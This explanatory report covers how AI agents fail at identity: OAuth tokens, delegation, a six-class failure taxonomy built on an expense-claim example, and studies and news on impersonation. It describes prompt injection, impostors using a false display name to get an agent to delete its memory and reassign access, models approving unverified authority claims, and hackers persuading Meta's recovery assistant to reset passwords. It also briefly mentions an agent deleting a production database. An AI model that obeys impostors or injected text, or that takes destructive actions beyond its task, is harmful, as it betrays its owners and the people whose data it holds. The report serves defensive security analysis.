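# How AI agents fail at identity: impersonation, credential reuse and confused deputies

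## Identity, credentials and delegated authority in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a set of tools. The software around the model gives it a task. The model picks a tool, such as a file search, a database query or an outgoing email, and the software runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. Most of an agent's work therefore takes effect on other systems, whose owners want to know who is making each request and whether to allow it.

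In computer security, a *principal* is a person, organization or program whose authority an action rests on. A *credential* is anything that proves identity or grants access, such as a password, key or token. These terms are harder to apply to agents, which separate roles that one party often used to fill. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user who requests a task, the actor that chooses each action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different.

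### One request, from person to service

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to find the third-quarter budget and email it to the company's accountant. The employee signed in to the assistant that morning. The assistant's software, the *host*, passes the request to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments. In this case, the call is a search of the company file store. The host sends the call to the file store with an access token, a string that the store accepts in place of the employee's password. The file store returns the document, and the host adds its text to the model's input. The model then writes a second call, to the email tool, with a recipient and an attachment, and the email service sends the message from the employee's address.

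| Step | Proof | Who checks it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee signs in to the assistant | A password, passkey or similar | The assistant's operator | Whether the employee typed every later message |
| The model writes a tool call | None | Nobody | Whose wish the call expresses |
| The host connects to the file store | The store's certificate for its web address | The host | Who wrote the files inside |
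| The host asks for the budget | An access token for the file store | The file store | Why the assistant wants this file |
| The host asks to send the email | An access token for the email service | The email service | Whether the employee chose this recipient |

The model itself does not authenticate to any service. It usually holds no credential and only produces text, which the host turns into a request that carries the employee's authority. Other services may also be involved out of sight. For example, if the file store keeps its documents with a separate storage provider, its server signs in there with its own credential, and the provider may have no record of the employee.

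### How OAuth grants access without a password

The tokens in this example come from OAuth, the standard way for a user to let an application into an account at another service. Users used to give the application their password instead. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that. The application had to store the password, usually in readable form. It got far more access than it needed, for as long as the password lasted. A user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all of them. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

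Hardt's example is a printing service that needs photos from a photo-sharing site. OAuth gives each party a role. The user is the *resource owner*, the printing service is the *client*, and the photo-sharing site is the *resource server*. A fourth party, the *authorization server*, issues the tokens; the photo-sharing site may run it or merely trust it. In the most familiar version of the procedure:

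1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The user signs in there and approves the request, so the client never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
4. The client trades the code for an access token, directly with the authorization server.
5. The client presents the token to the photo-sharing site, which checks it and returns the photos.

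With an agent, the assistant takes the place of the printing service. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that must fetch a document from a file store it has never used. Its first request carries no token, so the store refuses it and points to a document that lists the authorization servers the store trusts. The assistant can then identify itself with a web address where the authorization server finds a description of the application. Dissanayaka notes that this identifies the client without authenticating it as a specific agent instance. The authorization server can determine which application is calling, but not which running copy of it.

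An access token's *scope* is the set of actions and resources it permits, such as reading files but not deleting them. The token also expires. A sample token in Jones and Hardt (2012), which is part of the standard, lasts one hour. The client may also receive a *refresh token*, which it sends only to the authorization server and exchanges for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. The grant can therefore last much longer than a single access token.

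The usual access token is a *bearer token*, which Jones and Hardt define as one that any holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A sender-constrained token, by contrast, works only with its rightful user's key. An *API key*, a fixed string that a service gives to a developer or program, also works for any holder. Surapani and colleagues add that a service receiving such a key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

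OAuth records the user's consent once, when the user approves the grant. Dissanayaka observes that an agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. This gap between consent and action hardly matters for a photo-printing service, which fetches pictures and prints them, but an assistant with access to a mailbox might do almost anything the mailbox allows.

### Authentication and authorization

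*Authentication* establishes who someone or something is, and *authorization* decides whether that party may do a particular thing. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes authentication as proof that a claimant possesses and controls something tied to an account, and authorization as a decision to grant access. NIST wrote those definitions for human users, and the guidelines restrict the word "subject" to natural persons. The distinction is the same for agents, but the "something" in the definition of authentication matters much more.

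Web services use different status codes for authentication and authorization failures. Under Jones and Hardt's rules, a server responds with status 401 if a token is expired, revoked or malformed. If the token is valid but doesn't grant the required permission, the server responds with status 403 and the error "insufficient scope". For example, if an assistant with a token for reading files tries to delete a budget file, authentication should succeed and authorization should fail.

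The email is a harder case. Suppose the address book still lists the company's previous accountant, and the model picks that entry. The token is genuine and unexpired, and its scope covers sending mail, so every check passes. Authorization should still fail, because the employee agreed to send the budget only to the current accountant, but the email service has no information on which to refuse. Surapani and colleagues note that, in general, a scope such as "email.send" does not encode the task, the recipient or any limit on the content. The employee's sentence did contain those limits, but it expressed them in English as a goal, and the model worked out the operations itself.

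The same paper describes each tool call by seven items: the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope the principals delegated, the time and session, and the record of where the content behind the call came from. An ordinary token check compares the operation and target with the scope and checks the time, but it seldom covers the chain of principals or the origin of the content.

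### The layers of principals

Surapani and colleagues divide that chain into five layers. Layer 0, at the top, is the human user, the source of legitimate authority for every layer below. Layer 1 is the operator or deployer, the organization that configures the agent, selects its model and tools, and supplies its credentials. Layer 2 is the main agent, or *orchestrator*, which interprets the task and breaks it into steps. It may start sub-agents, which form Layer 3. For example, one might search the file store and another might draft the email. Layer 4 consists of the tool endpoints, which are the databases, file systems, mail services and other programs that carry out the final operations.

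The user and the operator limit each other's authority. An employee may ask for something that company policy forbids, and a company may connect a tool that this employee has no right to use. Below them, authority should shrink at every step, a principle called *attenuation*. The sub-agent that searches for the budget needs to read files but doesn't need access to the mailbox. The layers describe an order of authority, but work doesn't always follow that order. Sub-agents can pass work to one another, split it up and merge the results, and a request may go through several of them before it reaches a service.

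Authority can pass from one layer to the next by delegation or by impersonation. *Delegation* lets one party act for another while both identities stay visible, so the file store's log shows the assistant acting for the employee. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives the example of a token with a separate field for the actor. *Impersonation* means passing as another party. If the assistant signs in with the employee's own password, the log shows only the employee. Delegation over a single step is well established in OAuth, but delegation over several steps is much less settled, even with additions such as token exchange, in which a service trades one token for another.

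### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and in 2025 donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. An MCP *server* offers tools or data, such as a search of the file store, and an MCP *client* inside the assistant calls them. Developers can write one connector for a service and use it with many different assistants. In the sample call that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the version of 28 July 2026, the client sends the name of a search tool, a query, and its own name and version number. At that time, the main MCP software kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. For remote servers, MCP builds on OAuth, with the MCP server as the resource server and the assistant as the client. But MCP's authorization rules are optional, and they do not apply to a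 server that runs as a local program and exchanges text directly with the assistant. Such a server takes its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings and keys available to it on that machine.

### Prompt injection

Tool endpoints have two roles in the five layers. An inbox, for example, is a resource that the agent needs permission to read, and also a place where any stranger can put text in front of the agent. *Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. It can happen because the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of every file and message reach the model as text in the same input. Training can teach a model to prioritize the operator and the user, but cannot guarantee that it will. Suppose the budget file contains a line asking for a copy to be sent to another address, and the model complies. The email service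 receives a valid token and a well-formed request, but nobody has checked whether the line's author, who needed no credential, had any authority over the employee's mailbox. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization and a variant of the confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

### How agents differ from ordinary software accounts

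Companies gave software its own accounts long before AI agents existed. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human identity. A payroll program, for example, signs in each night and runs the same code on the same tables. Its administrator can list in advance the access it will need, so a credential that covers the list roughly matches what the program will do.

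No one can list all of an agent's actions in advance, because it chooses them at run time, partly on the basis of text that strangers wrote. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proving an agent's identity does not guarantee what it will do next. An agent can also gain new actions without any change to its code. For example, an agent that a company approved to read calendars poses a different risk once someone connects it to a payment tool.

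An orchestrator may also start sub-agents that last for seconds but leave permanent effects, and one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies. "The agent's identity" can then mean several things, which Otsuka and colleagues separate: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the particular running process, and the authority that a person or organization has delegated to it. *Workload identity*, a cryptographic identity issued to a running program instead of a person, covers the running process. It can show a service that it is communicating with a trusted process, but not on whose behalf the process is acting. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents can keep working across several systems long after the user's first request, and may need further privileges along the way.

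Many agents have no identity of their own. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues repeat from another source, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest use credentials inherited from people. Shared keys make it hard to tell which agent acted, and inherited credentials can hide that an agent was involved at all. An inherited login also usually gives the agent every permission the person has, whatever the task. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*, meaning permission that applies to every request a program makes, whoever prompted it. An assistant that runs on the employee's login could open the employee's payslips as well as the budget, because both requests would reach the file store under the employee's name.

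## Six ways an agent's identity can fail

Suppose an audit finds that an office assistant opened an employee's payslips. A stranger may have posed as the employee and asked the assistant for them. Someone may have copied the employee's token and used it without the assistant. Or the assistant may have opened the payslips while searching for something else. The file store's log would look much the same in each case, with a valid token and the employee's name, but the company would need a different fix.

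The classification below sorts such cases by which link between a principal and an action broke. It is this report's own, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Class | What goes wrong | The investigator's question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong principal | The agent accepts instructions from someone it should not obey | Who really gave the instruction, and does the agent answer to them? |
| False identity | An agent or tool passes as another, or hides what it is | Was every program in the exchange what it appeared to be? |
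| Wrong holder | Someone other than the rightful holder uses a credential | Who presented the credential, and did its owner give it to them? |
| Wrong purpose | The rightful holder uses a credential for something nobody granted it for | Which part of the task called for this use? |
| Confused deputy | The agent's valid authority serves a requester who lacks it | Would the service have refused if the requester had asked it directly? |
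| Lost in delegation | Limits or names disappear when work passes between agents | Do the original principal and the limits appear at every handover? |

### One expense claim, six failures

Ruth, a salesperson, spends two nights at a hotel, one for a client meeting and one for pleasure. The bill comes to €480, and she claims half. She forwards the bill to her company's expense assistant, an agent that reads claims, asks the claimant's manager for approval and arranges payment. The assistant holds a token for the claims database and another for the personnel system, where it looks up bank details. Her manager, Tomas, approves €240 in the company chat. The assistant passes the job to a payments agent, which has its own token for the payment service and pays Ruth. The record shows who paid, for whom, how much, and on whose approval.

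Now suppose Tomas never saw the claim. Someone opened an outside chat account under his name and sent the approval from it. The assistant read the display name without checking the account behind it, so it accepted the *wrong principal*. In every later step, a genuine credential was used by its rightful holder, so the payment service had no grounds to refuse.

Even if the approval is genuine, the payments agent could be fake. If someone registers a program under the payments agent's name and the assistant doesn't ask for proof that the company runs it, the assistant will send Ruth's bank details to an impostor. *False identity* also covers programs that hide that they are programs. For example, the assistant might write to the hotel for a clearer copy of the bill and sign as Ruth, so the clerk wouldn't know that a program wrote the letter.

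In a *wrong holder* case, the assistant may not be involved. For example, the payment token appears in an error log, and a contractor copies it and uses it from a laptop at home to send money to a private account. Because it is a bearer token, it works for anyone who holds it.

A *wrong purpose* failure can happen without an outsider. The date on Ruth's bill is smudged, so the assistant uses its personnel token to open her leave record and confirm that she was travelling. The record contains a medical note. The company issued the token for looking up bank details, but it gives access to the whole personnel file, so the system allows the request.

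Piet, a colleague, asks the assistant how much Ruth claimed in June. He has signed in under his own name, and his account has no access to other people's claims. The assistant can read every claim, and it answers him. This makes it a *confused deputy*, because it identified Piet correctly but did not check what he was allowed to see.

In the last case, the approver's name and the approved amount are *lost in delegation*. Everything goes right until the assistant hands the task to the payments agent. The assistant sends the hotel bill but leaves out the €240 limit and Tomas's name. The payments agent reads the total on the bill and pays €480. Its log lists the payments agent as the only actor, so an auditor can't tell who gave approval or for how much.

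No service receives an invalid credential in any of the six versions, so the investigator's questions need evidence about context. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, point out that the same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup or an attack. They define the context of an agent's action at step *t* as:

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*auth,ₜ, *G*)

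Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr* is the sequence of earlier actions and results, *M* is the agent's stored memory, and *E* is the state of the outside systems. *S*auth is the set of authenticated sources, and *G* is a map of which sources may reach which others. A service's own log usually contains only a small part of this information.

Siu and colleagues then set four requirements for every action: the agent must pursue an authorized objective, the action must serve that objective, the instruction must come from an authenticated source, and information must stay within permission boundaries. The false approval violates the requirement on sources. Looking at the leave record doesn't serve the objective, at least not in a way the company agreed to, and the answer to Piet crosses a permission boundary. The contractor's payment violates none of the four requirements, because the framework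 covers only what an agent does and the agent did nothing. A classification of identity failures must also include that case.

### An agent's own initiative or another party's request

Wrong purpose and the confused deputy are easy to mix up because in both, the right agent presents a valid token for something within the token's scope. The assistant opened Ruth's leave record on its own initiative, which is wrong purpose, but it looked up her claims and told Piet about them because he asked, which makes it a confused deputy.

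This difference determines which check would have helped. If the claims database had looked up Piet's permissions before it answered, it would have refused. The same check would not have protected the leave record, because the only people behind that request are Ruth and Tomas, and both may well be entitled to see the record. The company would need a token that covers only bank details, or a check that compares each request with the task.

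*OWASP ASI03*, a guide from the security vendor Adversa AI, has a similar example under the name "semantic privilege escalation". (OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, and ASI03 is its entry on identity abuse in agents.) An agent asked to prepare for a customer meeting also retrieves privileged legal correspondence that mentions the customer. Ordinary access controls don't flag this, because the agent has permission to read the correspondence.

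Failures without an attacker are common enough in public records to be treated as a separate class. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. No adversary triggered the failure in 92 of them, and 87 of those caused real harm. Not all of the 92 concern identity, and a catalog of public disclosures cannot give a failure rate. But the paper also compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and finds that an attacker triggers the failure in every test, so an agent could pass them all and still open the leave record when no attacker is involved.

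It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent acted on its own initiative. If the hotel bill had contained a line asking for Ruth's leave record, the request would have come from the line's author, and the assistant would again have been a confused deputy. The personnel system's log would be the same in both cases, so an investigator needs the text the model read as well as the calls it made.

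Two borderline cases also count as "wrong purpose". In the first, the agent finds a credential nobody meant it to use, such as an administrator's key in a settings file. If the operator's setup put the key within reach, the agent did not have to steal it. "Wrong holder" covers credentials that have left the environment where their owner put them.

In the other, the permission behind a credential changes while the agent is working. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) cites an OWASP example called "Workflow Authorization Drift". A procurement agent gets authorization for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase with the earlier token. The agent is still the token's rightful holder, and its purpose was legitimate when it started. OWASP recommends reauthorizing each action when it happens.

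### Incidents that belong to two classes

An incident belongs to every class whose question reveals a fault, so it can belong to several. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a stranger's request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction that the task is read-only. The sub-agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

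The orchestrator is a confused deputy, since it acted on a message whose author had no right to order payments. The read-only limit was also lost in delegation. Fixing either failure would have prevented the payment. If the finance sub-agent's tool had received and enforced the limit, the payment would have failed even though the stranger's text had already misled the orchestrator.

Prompt injection usually involves the wrong principal too. If Ruth's hotel bill contains an instruction to pay a different account and the assistant complies, it has treated the document's author as someone it answers to, and it has also used its own authority for that author. With Piet's question, the assistant made only the second mistake, because it knew who he was and employees may ask it questions.

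The requester can also be another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a confused deputy can arise when an agent without a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as authorized. If the first agent lied about what it was, the incident also involves a false identity. The paper also describes "orphaned instances", sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped. Even if they work as designed, their authority no longer traces back to anyone in charge, so they belong under "lost in delegation".

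Kumar and colleagues handle overlap similarly. They map their records to OWASP's ten categories, allowing several per record and marking the first as primary. They don't treat the resulting counts as estimates of risk, partly because the categories overlap. Counts of incidents in the six classes would need the same caution.

### How published lists divide the same failures

OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts for its list of ten risks to agentic applications. The third is "Identity and Privilege Abuse" (ASI03). Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of the project, describes it in the talk *Agentic Security* as the case where an agent "inherits more authority than it should have". The causes are weak scoping and delegation that changes as the agents work, and the results include impersonation between agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025),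 which announced the list, summed up the entry more narrowly as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

The entry covers several kinds of failure, and Sotiropoulos's example combines a failed handover, a leaked credential and a confused deputy. A coding assistant holds a powerful token for managing software repositories. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent that should have little access. An attacker sends that agent a request, and it uses the token to make a private repository public. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, another vendor's guide, also places fake personas under the entry, such as an "Admin Helper" that attackers register to gain trust.

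OWASP covers other identity failures under different headings. It puts instructions from outsiders under "Agent Goal Hijack", impersonated tools under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", and forged messages between agents under "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". A second OWASP list, which accompanies a system for scoring agent risks, is closer to the six classes, with separate entries for access control violations, identity impersonation and untraceability.

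Some researchers classify the weakness that made an incident possible. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, which proposes hardware-bound keys for agents, derived four failure classes from five incidents:

- *Ambient bearer secrets* are credentials that the agent and other programs on the machine can read, and that work from anywhere.
- *In-agent controls* are safeguards that run inside the process they should restrain.
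- *Over-broad scope* means credentials that permit far more than the task needs and last far longer.
- *Missing attribution* means that a service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from its user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it.

An engineer can act directly on each of these. But Ganesan chose incidents that involved coding agents or developers' credentials, so the classes may fit an expense assistant less well. The classes also don't cover Tomas's impostor, who needed neither a credential nor a flaw in a token's scope.

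*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) starts from the attacker and tests agent software against four threats: the confused deputy, the theft and replay of tokens, privilege escalation through prompt injection, and the compromised sub-agent. It defines a confused deputy as an agent that stays within its authority but serves an attacker's goal because of injected text. In privilege escalation, the injected text leads the agent to permissions that its task doesn't require. Piet's case fits neither definition well, because he injected nothing and simply asked. The paper also assumes that users and running programs have already proved their identities, so it leaves out most cases of impersonation.

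Kurtz and Krawiecka's *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) contains the broadest of the lists, the AI-Identity Risk Taxonomy. They say it has 37 sub-categories in eight domains, but their table lists 39. The domains range from credentials and access to prompt injection, supply chains, foreign states and physical infrastructure. Some entries are conditions, such as a password that nobody changes. Others are methods of attack, kinds of attacker or results, and a few, such as the concentration of data centers in Northern Virginia, have little to do with identity. One incident can therefore match many entries, and Kurtz and Krawiecka place the Silk Typhoon espionage campaign, which used stolen keys, in three domains. They rate each risk as critical, high or medium based on past incidents, regulations, surveys and threat intelligence, but acknowledge that the ratings are expert judgment that nobody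 has yet tested against large sets of incident data.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The team started with failures it had found in the company's own agents and then consulted other groups, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The taxonomy separates failures that are unique to agents from older ones that agents make worse. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists agent compromise, injection, impersonation and flow manipulation among those unique to agents. "Injection" here means adding a rogue agent to a system, not prompt injection.

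| Classification | Sorts by | Merges | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, "Identity and Privilege Abuse" | Authority that an agent should not have received | Leaked tokens, confused deputies and failed handovers | People who pose as an agent's principal; the nearest entry is "Agent Goal Hijack" |
| Ganesan | The weakness in the setup | Misuse on the agent's own initiative and at another's request, both under over-broad scope | False principals and false tools |
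| Dantuluri and Sundi | What the attacker does | Wrong principal and confused deputy, where both begin with injected text | Failures without an attacker; lost attribution, which they treat as a requirement instead of a threat |
| Kurtz and Krawiecka | The part of the organization concerned | Causes, methods, attackers and results | A separate entry for honest users who ask an agent for more than they may see |
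| Microsoft | Whether agents created the failure or worsened it; safety or security | Identity failures with others of the same age, such as memory poisoning | Whose authority an action used, as a basis for sorting |

Microsoft's division of failures by novelty helps a team that already has defenses decide what to add, but it is a poor guide to urgency. In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Pete Bryan of Microsoft's red team named four more immediate problems: agent compromise, prompt injection through outside content, ways around human approval, and memory poisoning. Microsoft counts at least two of these, prompt injection and memory poisoning, among the older failures.

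The lists differ most on Ruth's leave record. Under Ganesan's scheme, it is a case of over-broad scope, and the remedy is a narrower token. None of Dantuluri and Sundi's threats matches it, because nobody attacked. The nearest OWASP entry may be "Rogue Agents". Sotiropoulos's example of that entry is a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database during a maintenance task it had made up. The heading suggests an agent that has turned against its operator, but the expense assistant was only trying to confirm a date. Adversa AI has a category that fits the leave record. It also claims that its five categories cover every identity abuse incident, but none covers an agent that takes orders from an impostor.

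## Agents that accept the wrong person's instructions

In the expense example, the impostor needed only a chat account with Tomas's name on it. The assistant read the same name and words of approval it would have read if Tomas had written the message. The real and fake messages differ in which account sent them and who controls that account, but the text shows neither. The chat platform has a record of the account, but the model receives only what the software around it passes on.

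### Why text cannot prove who wrote it

That software does pass on some information about sources. It adds role tags to the model's input to separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages, tool results and the model's own earlier output. Operators rely on these tags to rank the sources, so that text from a web page can't override a user's instructions.

The tags carry little information about individual people, however. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models and found that none of the interfaces they used had a separate role for each user. When several colleagues share an assistant, the software has to put all their messages into one user role, with each person's name in front as ordinary text. A participant can also type a colleague's name, and only the formatting distinguishes it from a name the software added.

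Models also don't rely only on tags to judge who wrote a passage. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which tag enclosed a passage. They used the same neutral text under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they put text in the style of the model's own reasoning under the user tag. The classifier gave an average probability of 85% that this text was the model's reasoning and 2% that it was a user's message. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. An agent may therefore give a message that sounds like its owner some of the owner's authority, whatever the message's label.

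A safer check uses cues that the sender can't choose.

| Cue | Who controls it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | The account holder, who can change it at any time | What the sender wants to be called |
| Tone, urgency or inside knowledge | The sender | Familiarity with the subject |
| Claimed role, such as "administrator" | The sender | Nothing, until somebody checks it |
| Apparent location | Partly the sender, who can route a connection through another place | Where the connection seems to start |
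| Account number | The platform, which keeps it constant | That one account sent two messages |
| Signed session | The sign-in system that issued it | That someone signed in to this account, and when |

Even the last two identify an account, not a person. An account number also helps only someone with a trusted record of whose it is.

### The "Agents of Chaos" study

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and invited people to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, stored memory and chat. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a server on the chat platform Discord. It could also run commands and edit its own instructions. Every agent had an owner,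 the person who had set it up and controlled it.

Some of the researchers simply asked the agents to run commands, list files and transfer data. The agents did so, even though these researchers weren't their owners and in some cases nobody had introduced them to the agent. One agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a file of 124 email records with senders, subjects and message numbers, and then the full text of nine emails. Most of the records and all nine emails had nothing to do with that researcher. The researcher had accused Ash of a privacy breach and said that time was short, but neither claim gave them a right to the owner's email.

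When the agents refused a request, it was mostly because of how the request looked rather than who made it. An agent called Jarvis turned down a non-owner who asked for the Social Security number in an email, then sent the same person the whole email with the number in it. Another agent, Doug, refused a request to move a file, but Mira, which ran on the same model, complied with the same request.

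In another test, a researcher whom Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which Discord keeps constant, was still the researcher's, and it refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, and it accepted the name. It then followed the researcher's instructions to delete its memory and settings files, change its name and reassign administrative access.

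The researcher's user ID was the same in the new channel, but Ash had caught the impostor by comparing the account with its earlier messages, and the new channel had none. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID, not only the display name, into the agent's standing instructions. They call this a partial fix because it depends on Discord, and an agent may work across several platforms that share no stable identifier.

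The study shows that such failures can happen, but the researchers were looking for counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often they happen. Several researchers failed to pose as an owner before one succeeded, and one agent rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. The setup was also unusually open. In a later web version, Shapira and colleagues add that they did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent through channels such as Discord.

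### What models do with claims they cannot check

A model can also reject a false claim at first and accept it later in the conversation. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to develop them. None accepted the claim. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. They answered the questions using published information and general engineering knowledge, and asked for a verdict.

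| Model | Wrote a test? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No, because it could not check the answers | Could not verify |
| ChatGPT | Yes, as a test of knowledge only | Could not verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Accepted the user as its developer |

In the last three cases, the same model set the questions, decided what counted as a good answer and gave the verdict, all without outside evidence. Harder questions wouldn't have helped, because an impostor can get a good answer from a document, a colleague or another model.

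The false verdicts changed no permissions. Qwen and Mistral replied that a verified developer got no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal keys and server names. This is modest evidence, since the paper reports one outcome per model, and the Qwen and Mistral results rely on the models' own statements about what they would allow. None of the models had tools that someone posing as a developer could have misused. Abbas and Xu are more worried about agents that store their conclusions. If a summary records the user as a verified developer, a later session may treat that as an established fact, even though its only basis is the model's own verdict.

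In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how models decide when a customer makes a false claim. They wrote 130 requests, such as refunds and insurance claims, that written rules clearly required the model to deny because one piece of evidence was missing. The model received the rules, a verified fact sheet and a note labeled as the customer's unverified words. In one version, the note was written as if by a supervisor who had already approved the request. Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of these requests with its reasoning mode on and 3.6% with it off. In the other eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, this note raised approvals by at most one percentage point over a neutral note. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none, but it had also helped to select the cases.

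Most of the models were more vulnerable to a plain false fact, such as a claim to have attached a receipt. Yao and colleagues also tested timing by sending the same words either inside the original request or as a separate message after a reply of "Noted." The separate message got more approvals in six of seven settings, by up to 43 percentage points, and a second run confirmed the gap in four. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a later message as newer than the company's records.

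Telling the model that everything the customer writes is unverified helped, but not in every model family. Three of the four families then approved at most 5.2% of false claims that followed a denial, while Seed still approved 40.7% with reasoning on and 58.7% with it off. When a message in the conversation announced that the verified records now contained the missing item, the instruction lowered the approval rate of Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on from 97% to 75%. Haiku could not tell whether the company or the customer had written that message, so the instruction made it distrust true updates as well as false ones.

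The label "unverified" can get lost. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested models as safety monitors, which approve or refuse an agent's actions. Each of 40 risky actions came with a note that it was authorized. When the note was labeled unverified, the hosted model DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 6% of the actions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B approved 5%. Without the label, they approved 98.5% and 60%. Several other monitors approved most of the actions even with the label. The label can also be lost by accident. When Hu had five models shorten such notes for storage in an agent's memory, between 36% and 90% of the shortened notes presented the authorization as fact.

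### The Instagram recovery case

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts through an AI assistant that Meta had built for people who were locked out. In March, according to 404 Media, Meta had announced that it was extending AI support, including the power to reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. On the last weekend of May, pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for getting the assistant to reset other people's passwords were circulating on Telegram at the time.

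Meta discovered the problem on May 31. It told Maine's attorney general that the breach began on April 17 and affected 20,225 people, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. That number is best read as a maximum. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general describes its count of 37 users there as an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the rightful owners. The method may be older than April 17, since MacRumors (2026) cites a 404 Media report that hackers had known of it since March. Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that this method was used, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

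According to early press accounts, hackers persuaded Meta's assistant to give them access to other people's accounts. They made their connection appear to come from near the account holder's home, requested a password reset and told the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant then sent that address a code, which was all they needed to set a new password. MacRumors reported that Meta seemed to treat location as evidence of ownership. A threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compared the assistant to human support staff, whom callers can also persuade to give access to someone else's account.

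Meta said in its notice that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". The system should have rejected any request whose email address differed from the one on the account. Instead, it sent the reset link to whatever address the person gave. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that some internal checks had failed and that this "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

These reports differ on whether the assistant linked a new address to the account or only passed one along, and Meta's notice doesn't describe the conversations. But they agree that the person never had to prove control of anything that belonged to the account holder. If the comparison of addresses had worked, this request would have done no harm even if the assistant had been persuaded. Meta's explanation therefore supports the view that such a check belongs in ordinary code. It is less convincing as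 a defense of the whole product, because the faulty code was part of the recovery service that Meta had opened to anyone who could start a chat.

The reports also conflict on whether the hackers bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to the password. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* stated that they had bypassed it entirely. MacRumors wrote that this appeared to have happened in some cases, and CPO Magazine attributed the claim to some victims. But Meta's notice states that an intruder could log in only if the account holder had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who published the video also said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication.

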